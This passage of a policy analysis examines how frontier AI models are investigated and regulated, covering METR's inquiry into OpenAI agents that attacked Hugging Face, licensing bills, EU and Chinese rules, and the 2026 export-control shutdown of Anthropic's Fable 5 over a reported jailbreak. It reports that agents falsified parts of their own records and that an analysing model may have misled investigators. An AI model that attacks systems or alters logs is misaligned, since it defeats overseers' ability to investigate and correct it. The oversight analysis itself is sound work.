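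The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, including some they already had. METR says the extra visits led it to expand and revise the report significantly.

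To check the larger set, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set covered agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the main message board. An examiner who can't make this kind of check has to trust the host's selection, which may leave out important evidence even if the host acts in good faith.

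The investigators had access to staff and logs, but not to the main model or the records of how OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, a prototype, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They could reconstruct what the agents did, but not run the experiments that might have explained why the model behaved this way.

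The agreement with OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Redwood Research lists what this left out:

- how the behaviour arose during training
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were any good.

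A regulator would probably want to know all of these. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations that trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR says this could take weeks or months.

Many agent records were also too long for a person to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records. The falsifications the investigators found were obvious tests, but they might have missed more careful ones, so access to logs is less useful if the models under investigation can alter them.

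OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. A statement at the top of the report provides a useful safeguard by telling readers whether OpenAI removed anything important. The investigators say it did not, apart from omissions that the report marks. The findings are also unflattering enough to suggest that OpenAI did not control the conclusions. Even so, OpenAI had accepted the terms of the investigation and could have declined to hold one.

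### Can companies arrange the access themselves?

Supporters of hosting can reply that a company can invite examiners in before an incident. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. This could fix some of the problems METR faced. An evaluator already inside the company on 27 June could have asked about the alert, and would not have had to learn the company's systems in two days.

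Whether it does depends on the terms of the arrangement. An evaluator who can examine only models that are about to go on sale would have missed the prototype. One who can see everything but can't publish could warn only the company. And if the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, the evaluator has a reason to be careful about what to criticise.

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is to put in place internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

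According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is narrower than judging whether they are adequate, since an auditor could truthfully confirm that weak controls work as the company intended. The accord covers monitoring during training as well as deployment, so an auditor might see a model before its release. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor.

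The companies have agreed to a timetable. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of 4 December 2026, says they will each form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal controls, and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. An auditor may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. That is probably manageable in the first year, and hiring an auditor is progress for any company that had none. The arrangement will be easier to judge once it is clear how much the auditors can see and whether anyone besides the board reads their reports.

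### Who chooses and pays the examiner?

Under the accord, the company hires the auditor. It can pick a firm it expects to be agreeable and replace one that causes trouble. This matters even if the auditor is honest, because most firms would like to keep a large client.

METR tried to avoid the problem by refusing payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence, which it valued at about $400,000. It still depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They write that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commercial auditor with a contract to renew would probably feel this pressure more.

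Letting the state approve the examiners would give the company less control over them. California has taken a step towards this with a new law, SB 813, which requires a government agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. State approval alone would not settle who pays the examiners, and developers who could choose among approved organisations might still pick the most lenient.

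The government could also assess the models itself. In its comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, argues that building a private industry of assessors from scratch may be unnecessary when there are only about five frontier developers, and that a government team could be faster and more independent. The argument about independence from the companies is persuasive, and the small number of developers makes the job feasible. But a government that wants to use or promote the models has interests of its own, and it would need enough skilled staff to keep up with every release. The EU can combine the two approaches, since Article 92 allows its AI Office to appoint outside experts who answer to the Commission.

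### What researchers can do with open weights

Researchers can study an open-weight model without asking its developer for access. They can keep a fixed copy, run it without commercial filters and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. They can also examine its internal states or fine-tune it to see how quickly it stops refusing requests. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that open weights are enough for testing and comparing models. They are only sometimes enough for research into a model's internal mechanisms, because researchers may also need the training data or code, which many developers do not publish.

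If one group reports a dangerous capability in an open-weight model, other researchers can check the finding by testing the same model themselves. Nobody could repeat METR's work on OpenAI's prototype in this way. Readers have to trust the investigators, who had to trust much of what OpenAI gave them. The developer of an open-weight model also lacks a host's power to redact a finding or withdraw access from a critic who already has a copy.

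Hosted models could offer some of these advantages. A host could let researchers choose an exact version, promise to keep old versions available, and offer the model without the surrounding software. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* reports no known provider that offers both fixed versions and a credible commitment to keep them. These measures would cost the host money and might create security risks, but they would not require publishing the weights.

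Open weights reveal much less about the developer than about the model. They contain no record of alarms that staff dismissed or of stronger models that the developer keeps for itself. Outsiders who study an open-weight model may also learn little about a more capable hosted model that was trained differently.

When Hugging Face investigated the attack on it, its staff first tried to analyse the evidence with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. They then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours, without sending stolen credentials to another company. But they couldn't identify whose model had attacked them until OpenAI told them.

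## How would a licence for hosted models work?

An outside examiner can find a dangerous flaw in a model, but only someone with authority over the developer can force a fix. A licence is one way to provide that authority, because a developer that breaks its conditions can lose its permission to host the model.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the best-known version of the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that capabilities spread quickly. They called for safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and a way to enforce the standards, such as licensing. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

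As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the EU requires a licence to release a frontier model. Several American bills would create parts of a licensing system, and China's registration of public AI services comes closest to one in practice.

### What goes into a licence

The law first has to define which models need a licence. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to apply because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties from a tenth of that figure.

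Compute is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce the same capability with fewer calculations. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. A dangerous model trained with little compute could therefore fall outside the law, and officials would have to ask Congress to change it.

A revenue or spending trigger applies to companies that can afford to comply. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A middle tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. Because a developer must meet both thresholds, a laboratory that had spent billions but sold almost nothing would avoid registration and audits, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

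Measured capability is closest to what regulators care about, but measuring it requires testing the model. A sensible licence would probably use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which ones need restrictions.

The developer then submits its evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies in the upper two tiers would publish a safety framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, protect their weights, and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Before or when it launches a new model, every frontier developer would also have to publish a report that includes any risk assessments made under such a framework.

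A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing programme before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text on congress.wiki also calls for a plan recommending licensing requirements based on the test results.

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules would bind developers only as far as the government's testing centre could keep up with new releases. If models may go on sale automatically after 30 days, an overworked agency will let some through unexamined, but if they must wait until the agency finishes, a shortage of testers will block releases.

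The agency also needs a standard for passing. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. This test is reasonable but hard to apply, because an examiner would have to compare fairly predictable benefits, such as faster programming, with a small and disputed chance of disaster.

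The last two parts of a licence are its conditions and the penalties for breaking them. A condition might require the developer to check users' identities, keep logs or block certain requests. The regulator can learn of a breach from audits, incident reports, whistleblowers or victims, and can respond with a fine, a new restriction or an order to stop.

### Why hosting helps after release

A regulator can change the conditions on a hosted model after its release, because the host can change the service for everyone. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders use this ability. An order could cover only certain people, uses or channels of access, or apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. For example, the regulator could stop a model from handling cybersecurity requests from unverified users without restricting other users.

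Hosting also makes breaches easier to find, since the host's records show whether it kept a filter running or let in users it had promised to exclude. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Loss of control of a model counts, even during internal use, so the rule would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But OpenAI did not recognise the attack at first, so the 72 hours might not have started until Hugging Face announced it.

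With open weights, the regulator has to settle almost everything before release, since afterwards it can fine the developer but cannot recall the copies. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by listing the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. A developer that had safely hosted a model for a year could not simply rely on its old assessment when it published the weights.

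The bill's emergency orders would also apply to modified versions of a model, but they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone who downloaded the weights independently does not seem to fall into any of these groups, and officials might not know who that person was.

An example shows how much more certain the regulator has to be that a model is safe before allowing open release. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that its tests missed a dangerous capability. With a hosted model, the regulator expects to discover the problem and stop access within a month. With open weights, misuse could continue for two years while defenders adapt. If the harm is the same each month, open release has 24 times the expected harm. Better tests would have to reduce the chance of a miss to about 0.2 per cent to bring the expected harm of open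 release down to that of the hosted model.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the benefits of open release, which also last longer. They also depend on someone noticing the misuse of the hosted model. Still, they suggest a compromise: licensing hosted use first and considering release of the weights after some months of experience. This would not remove the risk, because people could still modify the model once they had the weights.

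### Voluntary review in Washington

The US government has so far chosen voluntary review. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the order lets developers give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before public release, mainly so that officials can examine the models' cyber capabilities. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permit requirement.

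The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the government is supposed to identify using benchmarks. As of late June, it had not published the definition or the procedures. Secrecy may stop developers from training models to score just below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat companies equally.

Voluntary review did not protect Anthropic from compulsory action. HSF Kramer reports that the company had shown the government its new model before release. Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreigners from accessing two Anthropic models. The ban worked as a licence in practice, because Anthropic needed the department's permission to restore access. HSF Kramer also cites press reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with approved organisations.

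A developer can decline the voluntary review, but it has to consider how officials might respond. Under a statutory licence, it would at least know what standard it had to meet and where it could appeal.

### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of the current proposals, would not require a full licence. Companies in the upper two tiers would have to file a statement of who owns them and pay a fee to develop or operate a frontier model, or face a fine of $10,000 a day. But the bill gives officials no general power to reject the statement because a model is unsafe. It creates licences only for the private organisations that would assess the largest developers at least every six months.

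Its power to stop a model lies in the emergency orders. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure in the July text:

- The Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order expires after 45 days.
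- A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding.
- The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.
- Breaking an order can cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Wilful violations are crimes.

The expiry dates and the hearing are valuable because they prevent an emergency measure from becoming permanent by neglect. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The government might still be able to issue another export-control order by giving a different reason.

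Trahan published a revised summary of the bill on 19 November, but no new bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, whereas her revision would override only weaker state laws. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

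Trahan's revision would bring the bill closer to the SAFE AI Act, which so far exists only as an outline. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties. The government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, and states could adopt stricter rules. The sponsors are still asking for comments, so the most important details, such as the size threshold and the appeals process, could change. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a separate proposal with the same name from Senator Mark Warner, under which a federal standards agency would lead model testing.

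Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. His office describes it, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, as oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development. Schiff had earlier called for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He also argued, as reported in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, that a company risks falling behind less careful competitors if it alone takes safety seriously. A compulsory rule would reduce that disadvantage, at least among companies under the same law.

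Two other Senate proposals would apply before a model is released to the public. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the government block a release and allow that decision to be challenged in court. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cantwell may chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

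The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals only with the final step, shutdown. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

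None of these proposals has become law. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, too few to end a filibuster without Republican votes, and Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation. A licensing bill would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has offered Congress a narrower plan. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds but also covers other causes, including chemical and nuclear weapons.

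The larger difference is who decides whether to halt a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt it, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the model first and defend the order afterwards.

A judge is a useful check on officials who might exaggerate a danger or punish a company they dislike. Anthropic has faced this risk. The Pentagon banned the company in February, and the June order made it suspend its best models for nearly three weeks. But going to a judge first leaves the model available while the government prepares its case. The delay could be short, since judges can act within hours in other emergencies, but the judge would have to assess technical evidence at short notice. A short provisional order followed quickly by a court hearing would deal with both problems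 reasonably well.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and letting the government block models that fail independent tests. These proposals are much closer to a licence than the October draft. Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, liked many of them but pointed out that the October draft, the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, contained none of these measures.

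### Europe and China

The EU imposes duties before release but does not require approval. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documents, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU as a whole. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce any risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

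Developers that publish a model's weights and certain information under a free licence need not prepare the technical documents or the information for other companies, but they must still follow the copyright and training-data rules. They lose this exemption if the model poses a systemic risk. A frontier developer therefore has much the same legal duties whether it hosts or publishes its model, but it is less able to carry them out after publishing. For example, the Commission's power to order a recall is much less effective once people have downloaded the weights.

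China checks generative AI services that could influence public opinion before they open to the public. Article 17 of its Interim Measures on generative AI services, which The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* dates to August 2023, requires a company offering such a service to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The law calls this registration, but in practice the company cannot launch the service until the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts the filing.

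China regulates the hosting of models directly. Its rules apply to services that are open to the public in mainland China and can influence public opinion, with no threshold for compute. Research and internal use are exempt, so a company that keeps a powerful model in-house doesn't need to file. Publishing weights does not by itself make a developer a service provider, but a company that uses those weights to run a public chatbot has to register.

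The rules also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". The same official can use the same procedure to test for dangerous capabilities and for forbidden opinions before deciding whether the service may open. This is a serious reason to write a narrow safety standard into any licence and let courts enforce its limits.

### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose an American company hosts a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company is large enough for every duty in the FRONTIER Act to apply, and it offers the model in the United States, the EU and, after registration, China. Six months after launch, an outside evaluator finds a jailbreak that lets users attack power grids, and concludes that an attack could soon kill more than 50 people.

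| Rules | Who decides | Standard | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluator refers the case within 72 hours; an order takes effect on delivery | Fast hearing, then federal courts in Washington |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three listed causes | Evaluator reports within 72 hours; the model stays up until the judge rules | The company can contest the case before the judge; ordinary federal appeals would probably follow |
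| EU AI Act | European Commission | Serious, substantiated concern about a systemic risk after an evaluation | No fixed deadline; the Commission may first negotiate | EU courts |
| China's Interim Measures | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Breach of the Measures or of related security laws | No fixed deadline for an official order; the provider must act promptly on illegal content | No special procedure in the Measures; general administrative law applies |

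In all four cases the company could switch off the model, or just its cybersecurity functions, soon after receiving an order. Most of the delay would come from gathering evidence and reaching a decision.

### Who would gain from a licence?

Critics worry that a licence would protect the companies that are already ahead. These companies can afford lawyers and testers, and can keep selling approved models while a new competitor waits for permission. They can also help write the rules, which can lead to regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

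Supporters reply that size thresholds exempt small firms, which largely answers the complaint about cost. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $5 billion over three years would spend about 1.2 per cent of its revenue on it, and a company with revenue of $50 billion a year would spend 0.04 per cent. This favours the larger company, but the expense is small even for the other, because the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties apply only to firms that have also spent at least $10 billion on AI. The cost of training a frontier model excludes far more competitors than compliance would.

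The exemption is incomplete, however. Anyone who trains a model above the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold must publish a report at launch and disclose serious incidents. The bill counts compute from both the original training and later fine-tuning, so a broad reading could cover even a small firm that adapts a very large open-weight model. Congress could fix this by counting only the compute the firm adds.

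Thresholds do much less to stop large companies from shaping the standard. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that when leading developers asked for regulation in September, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. The developers may expect to survive the rules and hope that some of their competitors will not, but they may also sincerely fear the technology.

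Commercial interests in licensing are mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell hosted access, so they would benefit if strict rules before release kept free open-weight alternatives off the market, but they would lose money if the same rules delayed their own products. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. Developers that publish weights have a reason to resist rules that they cannot satisfy after release. Chip makers and cloud companies that earn money when customers run open models themselves also have a reason to resist such rules.

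Large developers also gain from one national rule instead of many state laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, which would have overridden some state laws for three years. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, criticised that provision. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws.

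Compulsory assessment benefits private evaluators by giving them customers who are legally obliged to buy. In endorsements published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the policy group Fathom argues that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. Competition might also reward leniency, so the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to prove their independence from the industry and would let the government revoke verifiers' licences.

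A group of campaign organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the government to set the standards itself. This would make it harder for companies to write their own rules, though officials would still depend on the companies for much of the technical evidence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a broader proposal to license AI companies as well as test their high-risk models.

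Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that model-by-model approval can work. Common Dreams quotes them as warning that companies could continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval", because nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Their objection is strongest against a licence that treats one successful test as proof of safety. A licence for a hosted model can allow for this uncertainty by expiring after a few months, or by requiring new tests whenever the developer adds tools or users discover a new capability.

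## What happens when a government orders a hosted model withdrawn?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced two hosted models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. It used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, and did not need any of the licensing laws that Congress was considering. Users around the world lost both models within hours, and the government lifted the order 18 days later.

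### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to the Miami Herald, the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand, and a person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release.

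Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the White House. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous this was. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models.

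On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down. An Anthropic source quoted in the Axios article *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models, citing a "national security threat" without explaining it. Anthropic kept them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

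Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered a bank in France, a Canadian programmer visiting California and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

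Anthropic cut off Americans, which the order did not require, because the company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people sign up without stating their nationality, that they can easily disguise their location, and that an American user could forward the model's answers to a foreigner. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived, but Anthropic's older models stayed available.

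Anthropic could have kept the model available to some Americans if it had already checked every user's nationality. But it would have had to collect and store identity documents from a very large number of people in case the government issued such an order.

### Two accounts of the cause

Anthropic gave its account the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that Lutnick's letter gave no specific security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It argued that the flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, because other public models could do the same things. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers.

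David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, responded on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the flaw, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). He said that the administration acted "reluctantly" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). He also accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

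Both sides accept that someone reported a flaw, that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and that it did not. They disagree about how serious the flaw was and whether the company had a fair chance to respond. Anthropic could hardly fix a problem that nobody had shown it, and neither account makes clear how much it knew when the 90 minutes began. By that evening, however, it had reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed to be the basis of the order.

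Later evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the flaw was. Anthropic reported on 30 June that several less capable models, including some from other companies, had matched what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. It also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. However, Anthropic ran the comparison and summarised CAISI's opinion itself. In July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

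Amazon's conflicting interests complicate both accounts. It is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and resells its models, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown. It also sells its own models, and Rasser calls it a competitor. Amazon may have been worried about attacks on its customers, but officials had good reason to seek an independent check of its report. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), citing Reuters, describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week.

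Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, denied at a House hearing in July that the decision was based on a phone call. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). If CAISI had assessed the flaw before the letter went out, publishing even a short summary would have answered much of the criticism.

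### Back online, with conditions

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the order and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

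On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It claimed that losing access had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*.

Lutnick eased the order three days later. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and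 Fable 5 remained under the original ban.

A host can enforce a list of organisations much more easily than a rule about nationality, because it already knows which organisations hold accounts. If Lutnick had started with such a list, the defenders using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems might not have lost access to it for two weeks.

On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that he had done so after Anthropic agreed to three things:

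- to look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for a complaint
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further. The company promised to give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also offered a significant amount of computing power and staff to work with the testers.

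Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to meet its commitments. This is a broad power, because Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks in its models, as they do in other developers' models. The commitments also cover models that did not exist when the order was issued. One flaw prompted the order, but the government gained a continuing say over Anthropic's releases, with no published standard for using it.

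### Was remote use of the model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of controlled goods and technologies. It can also write privately to a company to say that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Such an "is-informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. The bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concerned specific customers, whereas Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner in the world.

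Lutnick cited two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. Section 744.22 of the export regulations covers military intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It is a strange basis for a ban that also covered Canadians, and he did not explain which military intelligence use he had in mind. The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An expert quoted by the Miami Herald said the department had never used this power before.

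The House members asked whether the department had followed the Act's interagency and public notice process for emerging technology. Kessler told the July hearing that there had been no interagency review, because is-informed letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Even if that is true of these letters in general, the Act's process could still have applied to this one.

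Whichever provision Lutnick used, there had to be an export. A company exports software when it sends it out of the United States, but the regulations also treat some disclosures inside the country as exports, which lawyers call deemed exports. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in California, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country.

Remote use of a hosted model fits neither definition well. When someone in Paris sends Claude a question, the weights stay on the server and only the answer is sent to Paris. The Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

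The government could reply that access to Claude is equivalent to a release, because a customer can train a rival model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that people can barely read. A skilled engineer can work backwards from the object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is helpful, but it becomes weaker if distillation gets cheap enough for an adversary to copy the capabilities that matter most.

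Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests another theory. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. If the model explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might be technology, and giving it to a foreigner would be an export. This theory would cover some answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To justify restricting them entirely, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep dangerous answers from foreign users, which the two sides disputed.

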